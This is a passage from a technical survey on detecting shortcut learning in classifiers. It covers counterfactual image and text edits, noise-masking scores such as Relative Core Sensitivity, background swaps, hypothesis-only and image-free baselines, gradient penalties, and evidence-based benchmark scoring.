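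The team chose training images from a public collection to create ten strengths of correlation between effusion and the standing view. At the weakest, 18% of the standing images and 10% of the others showed effusion. At the strongest, the shares were 81% and less than 1%. The team trained classifiers at each strength, generated a version of every test image with the other view, and measured the prediction change rate.

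The change rate rose from 11% at the weakest correlation to 47% at the strongest. AUC on real images declined as the correlation grew, but stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 across the ten strengths. A developer who saw only the AUC would not have known that the view was responsible for the decline. As a control, the researchers flipped, shifted and recolored the original images slightly without changing the view. The change rate for these edits stayed flat, so the biased classifiers were not just more sensitive to any alteration.

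The control used flips and shifts made with ordinary software, so it does not rule out that the classifier is responding to traces left by the generator. Regenerating each X-ray with its view unchanged would test for this more directly.

In another experiment, the team tried to remove the shortcut by adding generated images to the training data. Using the same generator for training and testing would create a circular test. A classifier could learn to recognize that generator's edits and give the same answer to both versions, yet still depend on the view in real X-rays. The researchers therefore used one version of RadCF to make the training images and another to test the classifiers. These were the results at the strongest correlation:

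| Training data | AUC on real images | Prediction change rate | Difference in AUC between views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data only | 0.703 | 59.3% | 0.084 |
| Rare combinations repeated | 0.734 | 46.8% | 0.030 |
| Ordinary random alterations added | 0.714 | 65.5% | 0.036 |
| Generated images with the view changed | 0.712 | 11.5% | 0.071 |

(The 59.3% is higher than the 47% in the first experiment because the classifiers came from separate training runs. It also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 points.)

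The generated images cut the change rate by about four fifths but left AUC almost the same, so AUC would not have shown the improvement. Repeating the rare combinations made performance most equal across the two views, so a comparison of performance between views would have favored that remedy. Yet almost half of that classifier's predictions still changed with the view.

The two generators may share some flaws because both are versions of RadCF, differing mainly in how much of the model the team adapted to the new images. The paper is also inconsistent about which version made the training images. According to the appendix, it was not the version used for testing, but the main text gives the testing version's name. A more convincing test would use a generator from another team or patients X-rayed in both views.

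### When an edit changes too much or too little

All of these results depend on whether the edits changed only what they were supposed to. For UNMASK, a graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits. The label was still correct in 94 of them, including 45 of the 50 for natural language inference, and the pattern was gone in 98.

A few bad edits can account for much of the measured effect when that effect is small. Suppose one edit in ten makes the original label wrong. A perfect classifier would lower its probability for that label from nearly 1 to nearly 0 on those examples, so its average would fall by about 10 points even if it used no shortcut. BERT's average drops on MNLI were between 7 and 15 points. Bad edits would matter much less for the toxic comments, where the label was wrong after only 1 edit in 50 and the smallest drop was 24 points.

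The five edits that failed the reviewer's check were borderline, such as softening "never" to "rarely", so even a perfect classifier might not have changed its answer much. RoBERTa's results are also some evidence that most edits preserved the meaning. It is the more accurate model, so its predictions should have changed if many edits had altered the meaning, but for three of the patterns they barely moved. Differences between two models on the same edits are therefore more trustworthy than the size of either model's change. Some researchers who test reward models, which score the answers of other AI models, rewrite a text twice so that errors introduced by the rewriting tend to cancel.

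Xing and colleagues checked their generated X-rays with separate classifiers. After edits to the view, the intended view was recognizable in more than 99% of images, but the effusion classifier's output matched the patient's original status in only 73%, compared with 83% after edits to the patient's age. Some mismatches may be the classifier's own errors, since it also makes mistakes on real X-rays, but changing the view seems to disturb signs of disease more than changing the age does. Damaged images might account for part of the 11% change rate at the weakest correlation, but they do not explain the rise to 47%, because the same generator made the edits at every correlation strength.

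The classifiers used to check edits can also give different results. Xing and colleagues used six of them to judge whether edits had changed a patient's effusion status, and the success rate for the generator RadCF ranged from 32% to 47% on the same images. All six classifiers, though, ranked the competing generators in nearly the same order.

An edit can also change a classifier's prediction by altering the wrong feature. In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023), Kumar, Fathi and colleagues trained generators to edit X-rays that a classifier labeled sick so that it would label them healthy. In the training data, most sick patients had a medical device such as a pacemaker. When a classifier trained in the ordinary way guided the generator, the edits removed the device rather than the disease.

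The usual measures of edit quality did not reveal this. They measure how closely the new image resembles the old one and whether the classifier's prediction changes, and these edits scored about as well on both as edits guided by a classifier trained with Group DRO. The researchers then ran a separate detector for the device. On a scale from 0 to 1, its output changed by an average of 0.76 for edits guided by the ordinary classifier and 0.22 for the others. Edits like those guided by the ordinary classifier are useful for discovering which features it relies on, but they should not serve as label-changing test examples, because the patient in the picture is still sick.

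Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) use the same idea in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* to search for cues that nobody has named. They edit a face until one classifier's output changes, then run classifiers for other attributes on the edited face. If editing away a "pointy nose" also lowers the score for "smiling", the two classifiers may use some of the same features. To test the method on a known dependence, they added 0.3 times the output of an "arched eyebrows" classifier to that of a "smiling" classifier. In one example image, edits aimed at the original smile classifier barely changed the eyebrow score (0.01), but edits aimed at the altered one changed it almost as much as the smile score (0.97).

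Some pairs of attributes that were strongly correlated in the training data, such as being male and having a big nose, showed little connection in this test. Smiling and having a pointy nose showed a strong connection despite a weak correlation in the data. But the classifiers shared all of the same network except its last layer, which may have made some of them respond together.

Testing one feature at a time can miss shortcuts when either one is enough to produce the prediction. Suppose a classifier predicts "cow" whenever it detects grass or a fence, and a photograph contains both. Removing only one does not change the prediction, because the other is still there. Each feature has a prediction change rate of zero on this photograph, even though the classifier does not use the animal. Removing both would expose the problem but would not show how much each one mattered. UNMASK's joint edits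 involve the same trade-off. UNMASK also cannot find a cue such as writing style or topic unless a one-line program can detect it.

### Training on edited pairs

If edited pairs expose shortcuts, training on them might remove those shortcuts. In a pair with different labels, whatever stayed the same cannot explain the difference, so a spurious feature that the editor left alone no longer predicts the label. Kaushik and colleagues developed their linear analysis of noisy features to explain why such training might work. The earlier experiment by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton allows a comparison between equal amounts of edited and unedited training data:

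| Training pairs | Original test pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Replacing most of the original training pairs with edited ones raised accuracy on revised premises by 20 points and lowered it on original pairs by about 4 points. On revised premises, this mix also worked better than 60 times as many unedited pairs. But the edited pairs in training and testing came from the same project, so the model may have learned how those crowdworkers tend to edit. In 2020, Huang, Liu and Bowman tested this kind of training on other inference data and found that it generalized no better than training on the same amount of unedited data.

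*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) gives another reason to be careful with tests that resemble the training edits. It found that film review classifiers trained on machine-written edits were more accurate on most reviews from other sources, while those trained on the crowdworkers' edits were more accurate on human-edited tests. The paper suggests that the second result may reflect the similarity between the training and test edits. Partly for this reason, the UNMASK developers used their edited examples only for testing.

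Edits can also teach a model to ignore features it should use. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) analyzes what happens when an editor changes only some of the core features. Joshi and He point out that this may be common, since workers who want to make a small edit can rely on simple patterns. A worker might change "a terrible film" to "a wonderful film" and leave a later complaint about the acting unchanged.

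The cow and camel photographs show the cost if we add a third core feature, the neck, that also indicates the right animal 80% of the time. A majority vote of head, back and neck is right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of photographs. Now suppose that an editor makes training pairs by changing only the head, and labels the result with the animal that the new head belongs to. The back, the neck and the ground are the same in both versions, so none of them predicts the label in these pairs. A classifier trained only on them would learn to follow the head. It would ignore the ground, as intended, but its accuracy would be 80% because it would also ignore the back and the neck.

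## What happens to accuracy when part of the input is corrupted or removed?

Realistic edits are hard to make, as the generated X-rays showed. A cruder test is to corrupt part of the input, for instance by adding noise to the grass in a photograph, and check whether the classifier is still right. If it doesn't use the grass, the noise should make little difference. The tester doesn't have to generate a convincing beach, but still needs to know which parts of the image are core.

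### Marking the core regions

ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, too many to outline by hand, so Singla and Feizi had a neural network propose the features and asked people only to judge them. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes, because the neurons just before such a network's output often respond to things people can recognize, such as a bird's head. For each class they picked the five neurons that contributed most to the network's predictions of that class.

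Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the five images that activated a neuron most strongly, with heatmaps of where it responded. They also saw versions of the images altered to activate it even more. Five workers judged each neuron. A feature counted as core if most workers thought the neuron responded to the main object, and as spurious if most chose the background or a separate object. The first version covered 232 classes, and workers judged 160 of its 1,160 features spurious.

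For each feature, Singla and Feizi then took the 65 images of the class that activated the neuron most. They used the neuron's heatmap as a *mask*, which records how strongly each pixel belongs to the feature. To check that five images were enough to judge a feature, they asked workers to compare the strongest and weakest of the 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers thought the heatmaps highlighted the same thing.

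*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the data set to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged only five neurons for each class. They found at least one spurious feature in 357 classes, and in 15 of those all five features were spurious. The other 643 classes may have spurious features that workers weren't shown.

### Adding noise to one region at a time

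*Core accuracy* is accuracy when noise covers everything outside the core region. *Spurious accuracy* is accuracy when noise covers the core region instead. If *x* is a pixel, *c* is its value in the core mask (from 0 to 1) and *z* is a random number from a standard normal distribution, the altered pixels are

for core accuracy: x + σ × z × (1 − c)  
for spurious accuracy: x + σ × z × c

where σ sets the strength of the noise. Singla and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and averaged the results over classes. A classifier that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

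Both scores are necessary, as the cow and camel example shows. Suppose the noise hides a region completely, and the classifier uses whatever features remain or guesses if it has none:

| Classifier | Ground hidden (core accuracy) | Animal hidden (spurious accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of C1, C2 and S | 80% | 85% |
| Follow S | 50% | 85% |
| Follow C1 | 80% | 50% |

The majority vote and the head classifier have the same core accuracy. Only the second column shows that the majority vote can classify correctly without the animal.

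The difference between the two scores is hard to compare across models because some tolerate noise better than others. A model that noise barely affects will have two high scores and a small difference, whichever region it uses. Singla and colleagues therefore divide the difference by the largest one possible for a model with the same average score. If *C* is core accuracy, *S* is spurious accuracy and *ā* is their average, *Relative Core Sensitivity* (RCS) is

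RCS = (C − S) ÷ (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator follows from accuracy having to lie between 0 and 1. If the average *ā* is at most one half, the difference is largest when *S* is 0 and *C* is 2*ā*. If *ā* is higher, the difference is largest when *C* is 1 and *S* is 2*ā* − 1, which makes it 2(1 − *ā*).

Their baseline was a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way, with a core accuracy of 52.02% and a spurious accuracy of 12.12%. The average is 32.07%, so

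RCS = (0.5202 − 0.1212) ÷ (2 × 0.3207) = 0.3990 ÷ 0.6414 = 0.622

The published value is 0.624 because it is the average RCS of four training runs. Adding noise to the non-core regions during training and penalizing the model's sensitivity to them raised core accuracy by about 12 points without lowering standard accuracy.

### What 42 image models scored in 2022

Singla and colleagues tested 42 existing models. The average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighboring patches, and 0.23 for transformers, which can relate distant patches directly. They took this as a sign that transformers rely more on spurious features. Six of the models show how the scores relate:

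| Model | Standard accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.18% | 91.16% | 82.32% | 0.33 |
| Inception-V4 | 87.55% | 81.93% | 67.70% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-18 | 85.42% | 78.69% | 48.21% | 0.42 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 93.09% | 93.36% | 81.40% | 0.47 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.22% | 84.47% | 57.59% | 0.46 |
| DeiT-B/16 (a transformer) | 95.76% | 94.62% | 91.61% | 0.22 |

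EfficientNet-B4's core accuracy is 9.23 points higher than Inception-V4's, although their standard accuracies differ by only 0.37 points. Singla and colleagues cite this pair to show that standard accuracy is not enough to judge a model. But EfficientNet-B4 is also 14.6 points more accurate when the noise covers the object, so it may simply tolerate noise better everywhere in the image. The two models' RCS values are fairly close.

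Wide ResNet-50 has a higher RCS than ResNet-18, even though the difference between its core and spurious accuracy is only 12 points, compared with 30 for ResNet-18. This is because RCS corrects for how large the difference could be, and Wide ResNet-50's scores leave less room for one.

The correction is incomplete, though. When the average score is above one half, the formula is equivalent to

RCS = (errors with noisy object − errors with noisy surroundings) ÷ (sum of both)

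and both error counts include images that the model gets wrong without any noise. DeiT-B/16 is wrong on 4.2% of clean images. Noise on the surroundings adds 1.1 points to that and noise on the object adds 4.1, nearly four times as much. For ResNet-50 the additions are 7.8 and 34.6 points, a ratio of about four and a half. The two models therefore respond to the two regions in similar proportions, but DeiT-B/16 gets less than half the RCS, because its ordinary mistakes outweigh the few that noise adds. Some of the gap between transformers and convolutional networks may have this cause.

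For one version of CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images, noise on the object added only 2.2 times as many errors as noise on the surroundings, and the RCS was 0.12. The comparison with other models is uneven, though, because the test images came from ImageNet's training set. Most of the 42 models had trained on those images with their labels, but CLIP had not.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses a different ratio. It measures how much the model's score for the correct class falls when noise covers the surroundings, then divides that by the fall when noise covers the object. The paper treats a ratio above 1 as a sign that the model relies on spurious features. It compares each image with its own clean version, so mistakes the model makes without noise are not counted as effects of the noise. However, the ratio becomes unstable when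 noise on the object has almost no effect.

### Unfamiliar images, imperfect masks and features without a region

A classifier may fail on a noisy image because it has never seen one like it, not because it needed what the noise covered. For this reason, Singla and Feizi decided against filling regions with black and preferred weak noise, which leaves the content of the image visible. However, high spurious accuracy may then only mean that the model can still recognize the object through the noise. DeiT-B/16 probably did not recognize 91.6% of the images from their surroundings, and RCS penalizes it for being able to recognize objects through noise.

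Noise also lowers accuracy sharply in some newer models. *Mind the Spike* (2026) altered whole images and asked ten *vision-language models*, which give text answers to questions about images, whether particular objects were present. Noise lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 22.0 points, while image compression and extra brightness lowered it by at most 5.5.

Comparing two noisy regions cancels part of this effect, but the regions usually differ in size and so receive different amounts of noise. When Singla and Feizi roughly equalized the average amounts for one network, they found similar trends. The RCS formula does not adjust for this difference in noise.

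The choice of masks affects the result at least as much. In the first version of Salient ImageNet, a ResNet-50 recognized 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any one of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any one of the core features, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Noise on the head leaves the duck's body visible, so this comparison may overstate how much the network relies on the water. The four networks that Singla and Feizi tested lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

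Singla and colleagues later found that the two scores in that procedure came from different images and that spurious masks often covered part of the object. To correct these faults, they merged each image's core masks, enlarged the result by up to 30 pixels, and treated everything else as non-core. With these masks, all 42 models lost more accuracy from noise on the object than from noise elsewhere. However, the new masks can count background as core. The images are only 224 pixels wide, so a 30-pixel border around a duck can include a lot of water.

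Some features don't occupy a distinct region of the image. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss attributes such as gender and race. Noise that hid a person's gender would also hide the person, so testing whether a classifier relies on gender requires edited pairs of images or a comparison of groups.

The RCS formula addresses only one of these objections, that noise-tolerant models look alike, and only partly. It assumes the masks are correct, does not separate the effect of a missing feature from the effect of an unfamiliar image, and does not apply to features that don't occupy a specific region of the image.

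### Replacing the background

Putting a real background in place of the old one avoids noise. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects with software and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, in one test set from the same class and in another from a random class. These are the results for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on images from the nine classes:

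| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The network trained on all of ImageNet appears to depend less on the background than the other network, although both lose about 20 points between the original images and the random backgrounds. It loses 13.9 points when an object moves to another background of its own class. Rough edges and mismatched lighting probably explain much of this loss. It loses only 6.0 more points when the background's class also changes, compared with 14.3 for the other network. Xiao and colleagues use this second loss to measure reliance on backgrounds. Across the models they tested, it was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet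 and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes.

Two of their more striking figures need caveats. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a classifier name the background's class. This is a worst case over many backgrounds, and even the most misleading insect backgrounds fooled the classifier on only about half of the other objects. They also report that a network needed the background for 35% of images, meaning it was right on the original image and wrong when the object was on a random background. Some of those failures must come from the cutting and pasting, which this figure does not control for.

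Deleting the object can also leave clues to its class. Xiao and colleagues removed a rectangle around each object and filled it with strips of background. A network trained only on objects against black still identified 23% of these images, about twice the 11% expected from guessing, apparently because the size of the filled rectangle hinted at the class. The researchers avoided AI tools for filling the gap because a tool trained on photographs of flowers might put an insect there. *Corner Cases* (2025) used such tools to remove objects from ImageNet images. Classifiers could still often identify a missing snorkel or volleyball, but they did poorly on classes such as Chihuahua. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) instead keeps only the object and places it on black, white or random noise, so that no result depends on a single kind of fill.

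More accurate models were better at naming the class from the background alone, but they relied less on the background when the object was present, so a model's ability to use a feature doesn't show how much it relies on that feature.

### Cues in newer vision-language models

Vision-language models can learn the same associations. *Saliency-R1* (2026) tests one such model by adding noise to the foreground and the background separately. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) starts with unaltered photographs. It uses GPT-4 to list things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant, and a detector to find the photographs where each cue is most and least visible. The researchers then ask a model whether it sees the object, and report the cue that most affects its answers for each object.

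On COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, Qwen3.5-9B recognized 96.9% of objects when the cue was present, such as a road near a hydrant, and 86.4% when it was absent. GPT-4o-mini fell from 88.0% to 67.6%. Choosing the strongest of many cues tends to exaggerate the gap, but Hosseini and colleagues found a larger gap than a random baseline would produce. Hydrants in photographs without a road may also be smaller or harder to see, which could explain part of the difference.

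They also removed the object itself by deleting the image patches that contained it before the model processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported seeing the object in 35.3% of the COCO images with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. In ordinary photographs that had never contained the object, the rates were 13.5% and 1.8%. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the rates rose because images with missing patches were unfamiliar to the model. The outline of the gap might also have revealed what the object was. Neither explains the 20-point difference between the images with the cue and those without it, since both sets had gaps.

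### Answering without the evidence

Some tests remove the very thing that the answer should depend on. In natural language inference, for example, it should be impossible to label a hypothesis without its premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone:

| Test set | Hypothesis only | Always the most common label |
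|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 52.3% | 35.2% |

The clues came from the way people wrote the data. Workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. To contradict the premise, they often used "nobody" or "never", or said that someone was sleeping. To write a hypothesis that followed from the premise, they chose general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", perhaps because the instructions for SNLI gave the example "There are animals outdoors." Data written by AI models have the same problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one model's examples did much better on other models' examples than on SNLI, so different models may leave similar clues.

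Like the results from the silent stretches of the voice recordings, these results show that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a model given the whole input uses it.

Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs by whether a classifier given only the hypothesis had labeled them correctly. The best full model they tested on SNLI scored 93.4% on the pairs this classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. They concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But a model that used only those clues would get almost none of the second group right, so the 72.7% is also evidence that the full model used the premise.

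In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly by rewriting the premises of SNLI pairs so that the correct label changed. They chose pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly. A RoBERTa model trained on standard full pairs was right on about 73% of the 300 edited pairs, even though the hypotheses still contained clues to the old labels. Its accuracy was only 42% on pairs where a neutral hypothesis had been made to follow from the premise.

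The "don't" in their title is too general, since *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and data sets and found that some models do rely on part of the input, depending on the task and data. Models may also use the clues when the rest of the input doesn't help. When *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) paired hypotheses with uninformative premises, RoBERTa was 23.3 points more accurate on hypotheses with known clues than on those without them, and it did worse than guessing on the hypotheses without clues.

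### Medical questions without the image

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran the same kind of test on multiple-choice medical questions that come with a scan or photograph. When they removed the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions associated with the medical journal NEJM, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those associated with JAMA. Many questions include a description of the patient, so a correct answer without the image can come from sound medical reasoning rather than a shortcut.

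To rule that out, the team selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. Guessing would give 20%, so GPT-5 kept 38% of its advantage over guessing when the images were removed. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, which is the better response even though it lowers the score.

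The wrong options seem to have helped GPT-5 answer questions without images. When the researchers replaced all four with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy with images rose to 90.9%, as expected of an easier test, but its accuracy without images fell to 20.0%. GPT-5 may have learned which answers go with which sets of options, or seen some of the questions in training.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six sets of questions about images and videos. Without the visual input, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, but these figures include lucky guesses. For example, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on a set of microscopy questions with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. If we subtract the 20% expected from guessing among five options from both scores, it kept 57%.

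GPT-5.1 usually scored higher when Asadi and colleagues asked the question as if the image were attached than when they said the image was missing and asked the model to guess. They conclude that tests that ask for a guess may underestimate how much a model can do without the image.

They also trained a small text-only model on a large set of questions and answers about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions must therefore contain strong clues to the answers. But as *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out, one cannot tell from an output alone whether a model ignored an image it was given. Comparing its answers with and without the image gives only indirect evidence.

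Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. This removed 77% of the microscopy questions. However, at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of questions, so the filter also removes many sound ones. The remaining questions are those that every model answered wrongly from the text alone. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on them with the images, which is below chance. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

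Swapping the image gives more direct evidence of whether a model uses it than removing it does. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they describe as a sign of brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. But GPT-5 still followed the new image about half the time, whereas a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and got almost none of the altered questions right. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the new images could be harder to read, which may explain some of the failures.

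## Can explanations and internal activations show which features drove an answer?

Testing a model on altered inputs requires someone to decide what to alter. Explanation methods instead take an answer the model has given and estimate what it depended on, for example by drawing a heatmap over a photograph or quoting the evidence for a claim. Other tools examine the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and answer. If these methods were reliable, they could reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought to test for.

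### Penalizing the wrong reasons

One of the simplest explanations is the *input gradient*, which measures how fast the model's output changes when each input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, changes slightly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used it to train models as well as to inspect them. Someone marks the parts of each training example that should not matter, and training then penalizes the model for being sensitive to them. The quantity that training minimizes has three terms:

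right answers: − Σₙ Σₖ y(n,k) log ŷ(n,k)  
right reasons: + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [ A(n,d) × ∂/∂x(n,d) Σₖ log ŷ(n,k) ]²  
small weights: + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here *n* indexes the examples, *d* the input values and *k* the labels. The correct label has *y* = 1 and the others *y* = 0. The predicted probability is *ŷ*, and the θs are the network's weights. *A* is 1 where someone has marked an input value as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The penalty does not require large gradients for the relevant input values, because a model that is confident for good reasons can have small gradients there too.

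Ross and colleagues found that the penalty worked best when it used the gradient of the log probabilities. The two-label case suggests why. If a model's raw score *z* gives a probability *p*, the slope of *p* with respect to *z* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is only about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. The slope of log *p* + log(1 − *p*) is 1 − 2*p*, or −0.98 at the same point. A penalty on the gradient of *p* itself would therefore hardly affect a confident model, even one that relied entirely on a marked feature.

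They first tried the method on five-by-five-pixel images that could be classified equally well by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same color and the three middle pixels of the top row had three different colors. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary training consistently produced networks that used the corners, and penalizing gradients in the corners made the network use the top row instead. This required marking the corners in about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training batch included some marked images.

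Another test added a gray square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. A network trained with the penalty on the squares matched the 96% test accuracy of the same kind of network on digits without squares.

The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose by validation accuracy when the validation data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest making the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms about equal in size. When nobody can mark the irrelevant parts, they propose training a model, training another with a penalty on the gradients that were largest in the first, and repeating, though someone still has to decide which model uses the right features. On the digits, the second model recovered normal accuracy,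 but by the last round some of the models had begun to use the squares again.

### When a small gradient hides a large dependence

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes near a particular example. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, point out that a model can be insensitive to a feature at every training example and still depend on it. For an extreme case, suppose a spurious feature *s* takes only whole-number values in the training data, and the model's output is

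f(s) = s − sin(2πs) ÷ 2π

The function f(s) = s − sin(2πs)/(2π) has slope 1 − cos(2πs), which is zero at every whole number, so the gradient penalty is zero there. But f(s) = s at those same points, so the output copies the spurious feature exactly.

Networks rarely learn anything this contrived. Heo and colleagues prove, for a simpler type of model, that the gradient penalty prevents dependence on the marked feature only if the learned function is very smooth. Forcing a network to be that smooth can make it less accurate. They propose changing the marked features during training and penalizing the model's loss under the most harmful change:

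loss( f(x), y ) + α × max over ε of loss( f(x + ε × m), y )

The mask *m* is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the rest, α sets the strength, and ε stays within a chosen limit. Singla and colleagues had already trained networks with random noise on the non-core regions. Heo and colleagues also search for the most damaging changes.

| Training | Digits, worst label | Diseased leaves, worst label | Skin lesions, worst group | Salient ImageNet, RCS |
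|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 0.479 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 0.525 |
| Harmful changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 0.587 |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 0.650 |

(The digits are harder than those of Ross and colleagues, because the misleading part fills half of each image and changes sides.)

Training on harmful changes beat the gradient penalty in every column, although its average accuracy on the digits was lower (67.6% against 72.5%). Combining the two methods worked best except on the leaves, where it did slightly worse than training on harmful changes alone.

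The large gain on the digits probably comes from the number of misleading pixels. Heo and colleagues analyze a linear model with *D* irrelevant features that each equal the label and one core feature that equals the label plus noise of variance 1/*K*. After training with random noise on the irrelevant features, the weight on the core feature is *K* ÷ (*K* + *D*). With *K* = 10, that weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but only 0.10 for 90. The added noise hides the label in any single irrelevant feature, but the model can recover it by averaging 90 of them. The gradient penalty does not have this weakness, so it complements training with noise.

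### Requiring the right evidence

Some benchmarks also grade the evidence a system submits with its answer. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) collected 185,445 short claims to be checked against Wikipedia. The system labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The *FEVER score*, defined in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), counts a "supported" or "refuted" label only if the system also submits at least one complete set of the sentences that annotators recorded as evidence. The best system that Thorne and colleagues built labeled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when correct evidence was also required.

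A system could have beaten that score without reading anything by always answering "not enough information". That label requires no evidence and applies to a third of the test claims, so the system would have scored 33.3%.

The FEVER score shows that a system's label and evidence were both correct, but not that the label was based on the evidence. *LOREN* (2020), which presents a later fact-checking system, nevertheless describes the score as rewarding predictions based on correct evidence. The system built by Thorne and colleagues finds sentences by their word overlap with the claim, and a separate component then assigns the label. If that component ignored the sentences and judged the claim by its wording, the score would be the same as long as the labels were. Judging by wording could work for some claims, because many annotators initially found it hard to negate a claim except by adding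 "not", and Thorne and colleagues had to redesign the interface to discourage this. The retrieved sentences also need not all be relevant, because systems may submit up to five, according to *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018), and these only have to include the annotated ones.

In the cow and camel example, a joint score for answers and evidence can still favor the classifier that uses the ground as a shortcut. Suppose every program must also outline the animal's head and does so perfectly using a separate component. The classifier that follows the ground would then be right about both the animal and the head in 85% of photographs, compared with 80% for the classifier that follows the head.

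The score can also be too low. The annotators recorded only about 72% of the evidence that experts found with no time limit, so a system can lose credit for choosing a valid sentence that the annotators missed.

Visual Commonsense Reasoning, introduced in *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), has a similar joint score for its 290,000 multiple-choice questions about scenes from films. A model picks an answer and then a rationale, and the score counts the question only if both are right. But in the usual setup, the model receives the correct answer before it picks the rationale, even if its own answer was different, as examples in *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (2024) show. The rationale therefore explains the correct answer, but the model may have chosen that answer for some other reason.

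Researchers have tried to connect the answering and explaining steps. *Enforcing Reasoning in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) gives the rationale component the model's own answer, and *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2022) trains the two steps together. These changes may produce better models, but the joint score still only measures whether two choices match an answer key. Finding out whether a model used a piece of evidence requires changing that evidence and seeing whether the answer changes.

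### Can people spot a shortcut they were not told about?

Ross and colleagues saw the gray squares highlighted in their heatmaps, but they knew to look for them because they had added the squares themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the person looking at the explanation does not know what to look for. They compared three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for how strongly a prediction depends on a named concept, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

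Researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognize dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a signal to the images of one class, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They judged the explanations against the results of an intervention, in which they added the signal to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the linked class. A network counted as reliant on the signal if this happened more than 85% of the time and as normal if it happened less than 10%.

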